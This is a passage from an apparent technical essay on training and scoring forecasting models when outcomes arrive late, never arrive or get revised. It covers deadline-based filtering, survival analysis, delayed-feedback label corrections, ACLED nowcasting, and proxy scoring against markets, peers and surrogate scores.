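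These results don't transfer directly to language models, which have another problem with delay. A FutureWorld model makes its forecasts at 20:00 on Tuesday, and half an hour later the system updates it using Monday's forecasts. By the time the system rewards Tuesday's forecasts on Wednesday, it has already updated the model once since they were made. With daily updates and a six-month wait, it would have updated the model about 180 times. Training would then reinforce or discourage reasoning that the current model may no longer use.

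Labels that never arrive are harder to deal with. Theorists usually treat them as arriving after the last decision, as *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) does, because a label that late can't affect anything. Older guarantees for losses such as squared error grew with the longest single delay, so one missing label among 10,000 could make them useless. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, proved a better one. Leaving out constants and a small term that applies even without delay, their bound on regret after T questions is

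min(σ ln T, √d_tot),

where σ is the largest number of labels outstanding at any time and d_tot is the sum of all the delays. If one label in 10,000 never arrives and the rest are prompt, σ is 1 and the bound is about 9. The older bound would be about 92,000.

But this doesn't help when a fixed share of labels never arrives. If that share is m, the delays sum to about mT²/2, whose square root is T√(m/2). The bound then grows in proportion to T, the number of questions, so it no longer guarantees that the learner will approach the best strategy. This is to be expected, because the labels that arrive might be unrepresentative of the rest.

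Joulani and colleagues' result that delay does less harm when outcomes are independent also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Labels that arrive out of order are then randomly shuffled, so the early ones are a fair sample, but this assumption is false for many forecasting questions.

### Why dropping open questions biases training

A question like "Will X happen by date D?" can resolve Yes on any day before D but usually can't resolve No until D, so Yes is overrepresented among early labels.

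Suppose a developer opens 1,000 such questions on the same day, half due on day 50 and half on day 100. Each question has a 30% chance of Yes, with a constant daily risk until its deadline. On day 50 she trains a model on the questions that have resolved.

All 500 questions due that day have resolved, 150 Yes and 350 No. For the others, the chance that the event doesn't happen within 100 days is 0.7, so the chance that it doesn't happen in the first 50 is √0.7 ≈ 0.837. About 16.3% of them, or 82, have already resolved Yes, and none has resolved No.

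| On day 50 | Due on day 50 | Due on day 100 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved Yes | 150 | 82 | 232 |
| Resolved No | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Still open | 0 | 418 | 418 |
| Yes share of resolved questions | 30% | 100% | 40% |

A model that ignores deadlines will learn to forecast 40% when the true chance is 30%, which worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01. A model that uses deadlines does worse because all 82 questions with distant deadlines it was trained on resolved Yes, which pushes it toward forecasting 100% on all such questions. When the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 100% worsens the expected score by 0.49.

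Labeling the open questions No is also wrong, because the model would then learn to give questions due on day 100 a 16% chance of Yes.

If the developer waits, the other 68 Yes answers and the 350 No answers will arrive by day 100 and correct the proportion of Yes answers. But if she opens more questions every month, or questions with ever later deadlines, Yes answers will remain overrepresented among the answers she has received, because they tend to arrive earlier than No answers.

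In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated this effect with 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew each event's true probability. Whenever he collected the data before the last deadline, the forecaster appeared to give probabilities that were too low. He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, including one about whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of Yes for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. The error was small in this large archive of mostly short questions, but it would be larger in a training set with many long ones.

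The bias can also favor No answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Someone choosing questions for a backtest in 2025 would include it, because her death had settled the answer. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could be in the backtest only if the answer was No. A forecaster that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

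Paleka and colleagues found that questions of this kind made up at least 3.8% of one existing benchmark, by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% of another, by Tao and colleagues. The first included a question about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. If a model with a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions learned to answer them correctly and with certainty, its average score on a benchmark with 10% of them would improve by 0.02. That is nearly as much as training improved scores in the 2025 Polymarket study.

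If training questions with distant deadlines always have the same kind of answer, a model can learn this shortcut without reasoning about the date of a test.

### Using only questions whose deadlines have passed

The simplest remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could be known by now. Paleka and colleagues recommend this for backtests, and Lehmann recommends it for any evaluation of forecasts. Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record. If a question has deadline D and reports normally take up to L days, a developer would use it only when

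D + L ≤ today.

The rule for choosing training questions has to depend on their deadlines, not on whether they have resolved. In the example, the developer would train on the 500 questions due on day 50 and leave out the 82 early Yes answers. Each of those 82 labels is correct, but including them would make Yes outcomes look too common.

This filter is easy to apply and needs no assumptions about how risk changes over time. But it can't provide training data for distant deadlines until they pass.

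The developer can partly solve this problem by asking about more than one date. If the model also forecasts whether each event will happen by day 50, all 500 longer questions have a usable label on that day, with 82 Yes and 418 No. Lehmann calls forecasts that spread the probability over time "the superior approach". His example is the 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the Survey had put the 30-year chance of a quake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can fully score the 30-year forecasts until 2038, but researchers could have scored annual forecasts as each year ended.

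Without annual forecasts, they would have to assume how the risk is spread over the years. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over 30 years implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^(11/30) ≈ 3.8% over the first 11.

### Learning from questions that are still open

A forecasting question that is still open provides some information, because the event could have happened by now and hasn't. Survival analysis can use this information. Statisticians developed it to study lifetimes when some people in the study are still alive.

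Let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by the end of day t. If it happens on day t, the model's probability for what occurred is S(t − 1) − S(t). If the question is still open after c days, that probability is S(c). The same expression applies to a question that resolved No, with c equal to its deadline. The log-likelihood of all the data is therefore

Σ log[S(tᵢ − 1) − S(tᵢ)] over questions that resolved Yes, plus Σ log S(cᵢ) over all the others.

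If the daily risk h is constant, S(t) = (1 − h)^t. The best estimate of h is the number of Yes answers divided by the total days the questions were open. By day 50, the questions due on day 100 have produced 82 Yes answers in about 22,900 question-days, so h is about 0.0036. The chance of Yes by day 100 is then 1 − (1 − 0.0036)^100 ≈ 30%, which is correct. From the same data, the developer got 100% when she dropped the open questions and 16% when she counted them as No.

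The weak point is the developer's assumption about the second 50 days, for which she has no data. Legislators often pass a budget just before the deadline, so the risk in the first half of the period can be a poor guide to the risk in the second. To support the assumption, she needs data from older questions whose deadlines have passed, or a good reason to believe that the risk is steady.

Lehmann also doubts that survival analysis fits forecasting well. It normally describes a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas a set of forecasting questions may cover unrelated events, such as a war and a company merger, that don't share a survival curve. This is a serious objection to estimating one value of h for all questions, but a much weaker one if the forecaster gives a separate curve for each question. The formula then works as a score. On day 50, it is the log score for a question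 with 51 possible answers: the event happened on day 1, day 2, and so on up to day 50, or it hasn't happened yet. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score. Mantic's model already produces a probability for every possible date, so its developers could score it this way. A developer can also learn from how a model's forecasts change when it forecasts an open question again.

Another remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of answer that are less likely to have arrived. If πᵢ is the probability that a question with that outcome would have resolved by now, and Lᵢ is the loss on its forecast, the corrected average loss over N questions is

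(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ/πᵢ, with the sum taken over resolved questions only.

Suppose all 1,000 questions run for 100 days, and the developer opened half of them 100 days ago and the other half 50 days ago. The older half has 350 No answers and 150 Yes answers, 82 from the first 50 days and 68 from the second 50. The newer half has 82 Yes answers and 418 open questions. Again, 232 of the 582 resolved questions, or 40%, are Yes.

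An event within 50 days of a question opening is visible in both halves, so π = 1 and each of those 164 Yes answers counts once. A later Yes, or a No, is visible only in the older half, so π = 0.5 and each counts twice. The weighted total is 164 + 2 × 68 = 300 Yes answers and 2 × 350 = 700 No answers, which gives the true Yes rate of 30%.

Weighting needs at least a few examples of every kind of answer. In the original example, where all the questions opened on the same day, no question due on day 100 could have resolved No by day 50. The probability π for those answers is therefore zero, and weighting can't replace the missing labels. When π is very small but not zero, a single surprising or mistaken label can dominate an update. At π = 0.05, for example, one label counts as 20.

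This method would suit FutureWorld's missing outcomes better, because both Yes and No answers arrive. If the programs found 75% of Yes outcomes and 60% of No outcomes, weighting the Yes outcomes they found by 1/0.75 and the No outcomes by 1/0.60 would remove the bias. Han and colleagues could estimate the two rates by rechecking a sample of the missing questions a week later.

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) applies similar weights in online advertising. Yasui and Fujita prove that the method is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the right answer as the data grow. It outperformed the existing method in their experiments.

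### When silence might mean "not yet"

Advertisers want to predict which users will buy something after clicking on an ad. A purchase confirms a Yes, but someone who hasn't bought anything after three days still might. Forecasters face the same uncertainty after a deadline passes. If nobody has reported 25 deaths in district D by 5 July, the report may just be late.

*Real Negatives Matter*, a 2021 paper on training with delayed purchases, defines a "fake negative" as a user who buys after the advertiser has stopped waiting but still soon enough for the purchase to count. A longer wait produces fewer fake negatives but leaves the model with older data.

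*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) added a second model that predicts how long a purchase will take. If a user has gone much longer than the predicted delay without buying, the method counts that as a No. If it is too early to tell, the lack of a purchase counts for little or nothing. The method assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a purchase that is still to come has the same chance of coming each day, however long the wait has been.

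The same method can describe late reports. Let p be the probability that the event happened, and suppose for now that every such event eventually produces a report, after an average delay of 1/λ days. The likelihoods are then

- pλe^(−λd) for a report that arrives after d days
- 1 − p + pe^(−λs) for no report after s days.

The second line adds the chance that the event didn't happen to the chance that it did but the report is late. As *Display advertising* (2017) explains, Chapelle's model is a mixture of this kind, and he proposed estimating the chance of a purchase by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. After s days without a report, the probability that the event happened is

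w = pe^(−λs)/(1 − p + pe^(−λs)).

With p = 0.3 and an average delay of ten days, w falls to 0.21 after five days of silence and to 0.02 after 30.

A developer can use w as the label for questions that have no report yet. After five days, about 118 of 1,000 such questions will have a report and a label of 1. The other 882 get 0.21, and the average label is 0.30, as it should be. Labeling the silent questions 0 would give an average of 0.12. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*. They use an auxiliary model to correct the labels of users who haven't bought anything yet, and prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss under the true labels. In practice, this depends on how good the auxiliary model is.

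The developer can't estimate both p and λ from early data alone. If 30% of the events happened and reports take ten days on average, about 2.9% of questions will have a report after one day. The figure is also about 2.9% if 60% of the events happened and reports take 20 days on average. She therefore needs older questions with complete records to estimate the delay, and she has to assume that reporters still work at the same speed.

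A cruder method avoids the wait. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes advertising systems that immediately label every new example No. If a purchase arrives later, they add a second copy of the example labeled Yes. When 30% of clicks lead to purchases, 1,000 clicks eventually produce 1,000 No labels and 300 Yes labels, so the model learns a rate of b = 300/1,300 ≈ 23%. The developer can recover the true rate as b/(1 − b) = 30%. But this estimate is too low until all the purchases have come in, which takes longer when delays are longer.

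All these methods assume that a missing Yes will eventually arrive. None of them can recover an event that nobody ever reports.

### Counts that grow after the deadline

A resolver can also find an answer on time and see it change later. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in ACLED, the database of armed conflict and protest. The researchers downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and recorded when each event first appeared.

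For the week that began on 17 June 2024, the database's 30 June release contained 445 events. By December, the database had 870 for the same week. A forecasting question asking whether there would be at least 600 would have resolved No using the June release and Yes using the December release. The developer can correct the label in December, but by then the reward based on the June answer has changed the model, and months of further training have built on that change.

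More than half of the events entered the ACLED database within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks, and 90% within 100 weeks. Many of the long delays come from bulk uploads, in which ACLED adds many old events for a country on the same day. Razakason and colleagues left these uploads out of their main analysis.

They then estimated what affects the chance that an event not yet in the database enters it in a given week. Events with more deaths appear sooner. Compared with events in closed autocracies, those in democracies are roughly 19% more likely to enter in a given week, and those in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that aren't truly free, are about 19% less likely. Internet access and looser government censorship are also associated with faster reporting, while national income makes little difference. But delays are longer where journalists censor themselves less. Razakason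 and colleagues suggest that heavy self-censorship may keep some events out of the news entirely, so they never appear as late reports.

Protests enter the database quickly, perhaps because their organizers want publicity. After adjusting for differences between countries, battles and violence against civilians have the longest delays, although battles have short delays in the raw data. Countries differ in the pattern of delays as well as the average. In Sudan, ACLED records many events in the first five weeks and then another group after about week 15. In Cameroon, the chance that an unrecorded event enters the database peaks around week 13.

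These patterns break the assumption that delay is unrelated to the outcome. If deadly events appear first, early training data will contain too high a share of them, even while the total count is too low. An exponential distribution with one average delay would also fit both Sudan and Cameroon badly.

Nowcasting is a way of estimating the current total from incomplete counts. Epidemiologists used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate recent infections before all the cases had reached the authorities. It relies on old snapshots of the data, which show how much earlier counts grew. If πₖ is the chance that an event enters the database in week k, given that it hasn't yet, the share recorded after w weeks is

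F(w) = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π_w),

and the estimated final count is the current count divided by F(w).

Suppose earlier snapshots show that ACLED records 35% of events in the first week and 25% of the rest in the second. Then the share recorded within two weeks is F(2) = 1 − 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51. If we treat the events of 17–23 June as two weeks old on 30 June, the estimate is 445/0.51, or about 870. I chose those percentages to match the later count, so the example shows only how the calculation works.

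The real share varies by week and country, so a good nowcast gives a range. The threshold question depends only on whether the final count reaches 600. The count will fall short only if ACLED had already recorded more than 445/600 ≈ 74% of the week's events by 30 June. If the share recorded that early was above 74% in only 5 of the last 100 comparable weeks, the resolver could give the question a provisional label of 0.95 instead of a firm No. It could also wait 20 weeks, which is usually long enough for everything except the bulk uploads to arrive.

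Razakason and colleagues supply the groundwork for nowcasts but don't produce any. That groundwork is needed because a nowcast that used one average delay for all of Africa would overcorrect where reporting is fast and undercorrect where it is slow. The method also requires saved copies of old releases. ACLED changes an event's timestamp whenever it edits the record, so the current database doesn't show when the event first appeared.

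Question writers can avoid some of this trouble by naming the release that will settle the question, such as the one published 20 weeks after the events. Everyone then knows which number to forecast, and later revisions can't change the answer. However, forecasters must wait nearly five months for the answer to a question about a single week.

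## Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

A developer who can't wait for an outcome can score a forecast against a proxy, a substitute that is available sooner. Suppose her model gives a peace agreement in district D, in December 2026, a 40% chance of holding until 2035. A month later she could compare that forecast with the price on a betting market, the average answer of a panel of experts, or the model's own latest forecast. Using a proxy as the label is called proxy resolution. It provides a label within weeks, but it trains the model to predict the proxy, which helps only if the proxy is right on average.

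### The condition for a valid proxy

Let Z be the proxy, a number between 0 and 1, and let m be its average given everything the forecaster knows. If she forecasts q, her expected squared error is

E[(q − Z)²] = Var(Z) + (q − m)²,

where the variance also takes into account what she knows. Her choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = m. The best forecast is therefore the proxy's average, and this is the event's probability only if the proxy is unbiased. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that squared error against a proxy is strictly proper exactly when this condition holds.

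A proxy can be a valid label even if every individual value is wrong, as long as the values average to the event's true probability. If an event has a 0.3 chance, a proxy that is 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half is valid. The outcome itself is an extreme example, since it is always 0 or 1 but still averages 0.3.

Market errors must average out to zero given everything the forecaster knows. Suppose market prices are 0.1 too high for elections and 0.1 too low for wars. These errors may cancel across the whole market, but a model can tell an election from a war, so it will learn both errors.

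A good proxy is much less noisy than the outcome. The outcome of an event with a 0.3 chance has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An unbiased price with a standard error of 0.05 has a variance of 0.0025, which is 84 times smaller. Suppose that during GRPO the model answers the question twice, with 0.3 and 0.5. If the answers are scored against the outcome, 0.5 scores better whenever the event happens, so training pushes in the wrong direction on three questions in ten. If they are scored against the price, 0.5 scores better only when the price is above 0.4, which is two standard errors above its average and should happen about 2% of the time.

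A model trained on a biased proxy learns the bias. If a crowd's forecast is 0.60 when the right probability is 0.75, the model learns to forecast 0.60, however many questions it trains on. This adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its expected Brier score on each question. Outcomes are noisier than the crowd's forecasts, but their noise averages out over many questions. If a developer estimated the probability from the outcomes of n identical questions, the expected squared error would be 0.75 × 0.25/n, which falls below 0.0225 once n reaches nine. Real questions are never identical, so a model needs far more outcomes than that. Still, a biased proxy is most useful when outcomes are scarce, and a developer should replace it with outcomes as they arrive.

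A model can become more accurate than the proxy it trains on if the proxy's errors are random. It can't predict random errors, so it learns the average, which is more accurate than any single label. If the errors are predictable from the question, the model learns to reproduce them, because doing so earns a better score. It also doesn't learn to use evidence that the proxy doesn't reflect. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a ceasefire is collapsing and no trader reads it. A model that lowers its probability that the ceasefire will hold moves away from the market price and loses reward.

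Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, simulated learning from a noisy proxy. A decision-maker had to choose between two actions. It and several agents each had a signal about one of the actions, and each signal was right two times in three. The decision-maker used its own signal as the proxy and scored the agents on how well they forecast it. After training, the system performed about as well as a Bayesian calculation that used all the agents' signals.

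But the agents' forecasts were probabilities of a good signal, not of success. An action that is certain to succeed gives a good signal only two-thirds of the time, so the best forecast for it is 0.67, and the best forecast for a certain failure is 0.33. The decision-maker could still see which action looked better, and it learned to interpret the forecasts by observing the results of the actions it took. A proxy like this can be good enough for choosing between options, but a forecaster trained on it would learn the wrong probabilities.

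### Market prices

A market price is a valid label if it is an accurate probability based on at least everything the forecaster knew. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a probability of 0.3, and tomorrow's news will either raise the correct probability to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. The chance of a rise must be one in four, because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. If a rise were more likely, 0.3 would already be too low. Better-informed probabilities therefore average out to the earlier one, even though each differs from it.

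One reason to score a forecast against a market price from some days later is that traders will have had time to find whatever the forecaster had read. The developer also has to hide the current price from the model, which could otherwise score well by copying it.

Market prices were more accurate than the trained models in both the 2025 Polymarket study and *Do Your Own Research*. Neither study used prices as labels, but models like these could have learned from them.

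Prices for distant events are less trustworthy. If a contract on an event in 2035 trades at 3 cents and the event is practically impossible, a trader can buy the opposite side for 97 cents and collect a dollar nine years later, a return of about 0.3% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, few people will bother, and the price can stay at 3 cents. This is a serious limitation because developers most need a proxy for long-term questions.

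ForecastBench at first scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast, then against the outcome once a question resolved. The 2026 leaderboard seems to score only resolved market questions. *The copier line*, a forum post that works through the benchmark's code, reproduces the superforecasters' published market score of 75.6 and reports that it is based on 57 resolved market questions.

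ForecastBench now uses the market price to measure how hard each question was. It compares each forecaster's error with the squared error of the price on the day forecasts were due. The new rule rewards forecasters for beating the market, whereas the old one penalized any disagreement with it until the question resolved. By the post's figures, someone who copied every price would score about 72.3 on what Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100, where an uninformed guess scores 50. The drawback is that the new rule provides less data on distant events. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the benchmark's shortcomings, correctly points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these are mostly short-term.

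### The model's own later forecasts

Many questions have no market. A developer can still ask her model the same question every month and use each new forecast as the label for the one before. This is temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988. If q₁ is the January forecast and q₂ the February forecast, the simplest version changes the January forecast to

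q₁ + α(q₂ − q₁),

where α is a small step size. The March forecast then serves as the label for February, and so on until the outcome becomes the label for the last forecast. The reasoning is the same as for later prices. In February the model has everything it had in January and a month of further news, so its new forecast is a valid label if it is right on average.

A model's forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a model forecasts 0.6 every month, each forecast perfectly matches the later one used as its label until an outcome arrives. If the true chance is 0.3, outcomes first correct only the final forecast. That forecast then becomes a better label for the one before it, and the correction moves back one forecast at a time. For a question that runs until 2035, with no similar questions already resolved, the correction can't start until 2035.

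The method works better when some of the questions resolve early. Suppose peace agreements have a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and the model forecasts whether one will last nine years. A year later, the label is 0 if the agreement has collapsed, and otherwise it is the model's new probability that the agreement will last eight more years. The true chances are 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for nine years and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 for eight. If the model puts the eight-year chance at 0.60, which is 0.17 too high, the average label for the nine-year forecast is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is 0.15 too high.

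So nine-tenths of the error in each forecast spreads to the one before it, and the real collapses remove the rest. Small errors can still accumulate. If every forecast ends up 0.01 above its average label, the nine-year forecast will be too high by

0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸) ≈ 0.06.

If labels came from forecasts made three years later instead of one year later, errors would build up over fewer steps, but each label would take longer to arrive.

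The developer must also treat the later forecast as fixed. If she rewards the later forecast for agreeing with the earlier one, the model can get a perfect score by ignoring the news.

### Other people's forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues used a crowd's forecasts as the proxy. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community, and covered 98 questions and 426 forecasters. For each question they averaged the forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%. If the average is a, their proxy is

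a²/(a² + (1 − a)²),

which turns 0.70 into about 0.84.

They explain the adjustment with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads. Each should then give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. Someone who knew about both flips would say 76%, because two heads are stronger evidence than one, so the plain average of 68% is too cautious. If both people had watched the same flip, 68% would be right, so the best adjustment depends on how much of their information they share.

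The researchers then tested whether the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters. They took 210 pairs who had at least 60 questions in common, scored each pair on up to 30 questions, and checked whether the same forecaster won on 30 other questions with known outcomes. They estimate that with 30 questions, the proxy picks the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes. One would expect this pattern from a label with little noise and some bias.

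Developers might find another of their results more useful. When the researchers applied the proxy to the same 30 questions they later scored with outcomes, it predicted the winner 71% of the time. Real outcomes from 30 different questions predicted the winner no more often. A crowd's opinion of the current questions was as informative about who would do well on them as a track record on 30 other questions.

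In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each forecaster by how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself.

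Their first experiment used questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the actual values, and told another that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A control group competed for randomly drawn prizes. The main measure was in standard deviations, with lower values for better forecasts. The medians were −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, scoring on outcomes was significantly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

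This shows that people work about as hard to match experts as to match reality. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring between equals. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) points out that the participants had to predict superforecasters, whom they probably considered much better than themselves. They had less reason to guess the other forecasters' mistakes than they would have had if predicting their peers.

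The second experiment did use two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their ranking can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what the policies would have done. Later research supports some of it, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives less support to the forecasters' choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

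The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So two teams can agree closely on the effects of policies even when the forecasters as a whole badly misjudge the epidemic. Karger and other colleagues have since proposed the method for long-range questions about threats to humanity's survival, where similar mistakes would be even harder to notice.

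### Correcting for known error rates

A developer can still use a biased proxy if she knows how often it is wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to change the score so that the errors cancel on average.

Take a proxy that says Yes or No. Let its miss rate e₁ be the chance that it says No when the event happens, and its false-alarm rate e₀ the chance that it says Yes when the event doesn't happen. For a given forecast, let S₁ be the ordinary score if the event happens and S₀ the score if it doesn't. The developer needs two new scores, C₁ for when the proxy says Yes and C₀ for when it says No, that average to the right score in both cases:

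- (1 − e₁)C₁ + e₁C₀ = S₁ if the event happens
- e₀C₁ + (1 − e₀)C₀ = S₀ if it doesn't.

Solving this pair of equations gives

C₁ = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

C₀ = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

Suppose the miss rate is 0.2, the false-alarm rate is 0.1, and the forecast is 0.7. The ordinary Brier scores are S₁ = 0.09 and S₀ = 0.49. The corrected scores are

C₁ = (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49)/0.7 ≈ −0.024

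C₀ = (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09)/0.7 ≈ 0.547.

If the event happens, the proxy says Yes 80% of the time, and the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 ≈ 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the proxy says Yes 10% of the time, and the average is 0.1 × (−0.024) + 0.9 × 0.547 ≈ 0.49. These averages match the Brier scores the true outcomes would give, although no single corrected score does. The corrected score for a Yes is negative, which an ordinary Brier score never is, because it compensates for the times when the event happens and the proxy misses it.

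Without the correction, a model would learn how often the proxy is Yes. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, that frequency is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

For the Brier score, the developer can instead correct the label, replacing Yes with (1 − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁) ≈ 1.29 and No with −e₀/(1 − e₀ − e₁) ≈ −0.14, and then use ordinary squared error. These labels average 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so the proxy now meets the condition for validity. The two methods' scores differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average reward, so the model learns the same thing either way.

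The correction increases the noise. It stretches the gap between the two possible scores from S₀ − S₁ to (S₀ − S₁)/(1 − e₀ − e₁), in this case from 0.40 to 0.57. If r is the chance that the proxy says Yes, the variance of the corrected score is

(S₀ − S₁)² × r(1 − r)/(1 − e₀ − e₁)².

For an event with a 0.7 chance, r is 0.59 and the variance is 0.079, compared with 0.034 for true outcomes, so the developer needs more than twice as many questions for the same precision. If both error rates were 0.4, she would need about 30 times as many. If the two rates add up to 1, the proxy is Yes equally often whether or not the event happens, so no correction can recover information about the event from it.

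She also needs the right error rates. Suppose she assumes a miss rate of 0.2 when it is really 0.3. For an event with a 0.7 chance, the proxy is Yes 52% of the time, and her correction raises this to (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.60, which is closer to 0.70 but still well short of it. The same arithmetic applies to news reports with known error rates.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without any outcomes, using how often forecasters agree. Suppose 30% of the events happen, and every forecaster has a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Each forecaster then says Yes on 31% of the questions, two chosen at random both say Yes on 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 19.9%, and three all say Yes on about 15.4%. Only one pair of error rates fits all three percentages, provided the developer knows whether more or less than half of the events happen. She doesn't need to know the exact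 share, but without this much she couldn't tell accurate forecasters from those who always say the opposite of what they believe. If the forecasters give probabilities, the method first converts each one to a Yes or No at random, so that 0.7 becomes Yes 70% of the time.

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a practical use of surrogate scores. A US defense research program wanted to know how likely about 3,000 social science papers were to hold up if other researchers repeated the work, but it could repeat only about 250 studies. The Replication Markets team planned to use surrogate scores to reward forecasts in its surveys because most of the questions would never have an answer.

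### When the peers are wrong together

The agreement method assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the outcome, so it can fail badly when forecasters share sources. Suppose the three forecasters in the last example all copy one another. They still miss 20% of the events and raise false alarms on 10% of the others, but now all three say Yes on the same 31% of questions. Given the true base rate of 30%, the equations put both error rates at 2.5%, because they treat agreement that comes from copying as evidence of accuracy.

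Averaging forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors are independent, averaging ten forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.06. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand forecasts reduces it only to 0.14.

Copies of one model are an especially bad choice of peers, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer penalizes each forecast in a GRPO group by its squared distance from the group's average. With forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the rewards are −0.09, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.09. Training makes 0.4 and 0.6 more likely and 0.2 and 0.8 less likely, whether the true chance is 0.7 or 0.1, so the model becomes more consistent but not more accurate.

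Training a model to imitate the average of its own answers may help, but only a little, if that average is better than a typical answer. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model slightly improved its Brier score on the Metaculus questions but slightly worsened it on the generated ones.

A better option is to give the copies different articles to read. Like the two people with private coin flips, each copy then has information the others lack, and their combined forecasts contain more than any single copy had. This doesn't correct misjudgments they share, such as a tendency to overestimate the probability of dramatic events. Using models from different developers may help, since Mantic found that its trained model's errors differed from those of other leading models. But these models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to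 be independent.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling. Nobody gains by being the only one to change her answer, so each outcome is stable. The researchers propose including at least one person whom everyone knows to be conscientious. If the others also believe that careful work leads to a single answer, their best option is to do that work too.

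They also consider a forecaster who has read something the other team hasn't, such as an article in a language few people know. Matching the other team's median would mean ignoring it. They reply that if each person in a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody does is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. But one reader barely moves a median, so this works only if that reader tells her teammates and they believe her. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

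Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. He describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their answers compared with others'. The players quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid more, and ended up less honest than people who received a flat fee. Lehmann notes that the game made cheating unusually easy and that telling the truth required no effort.

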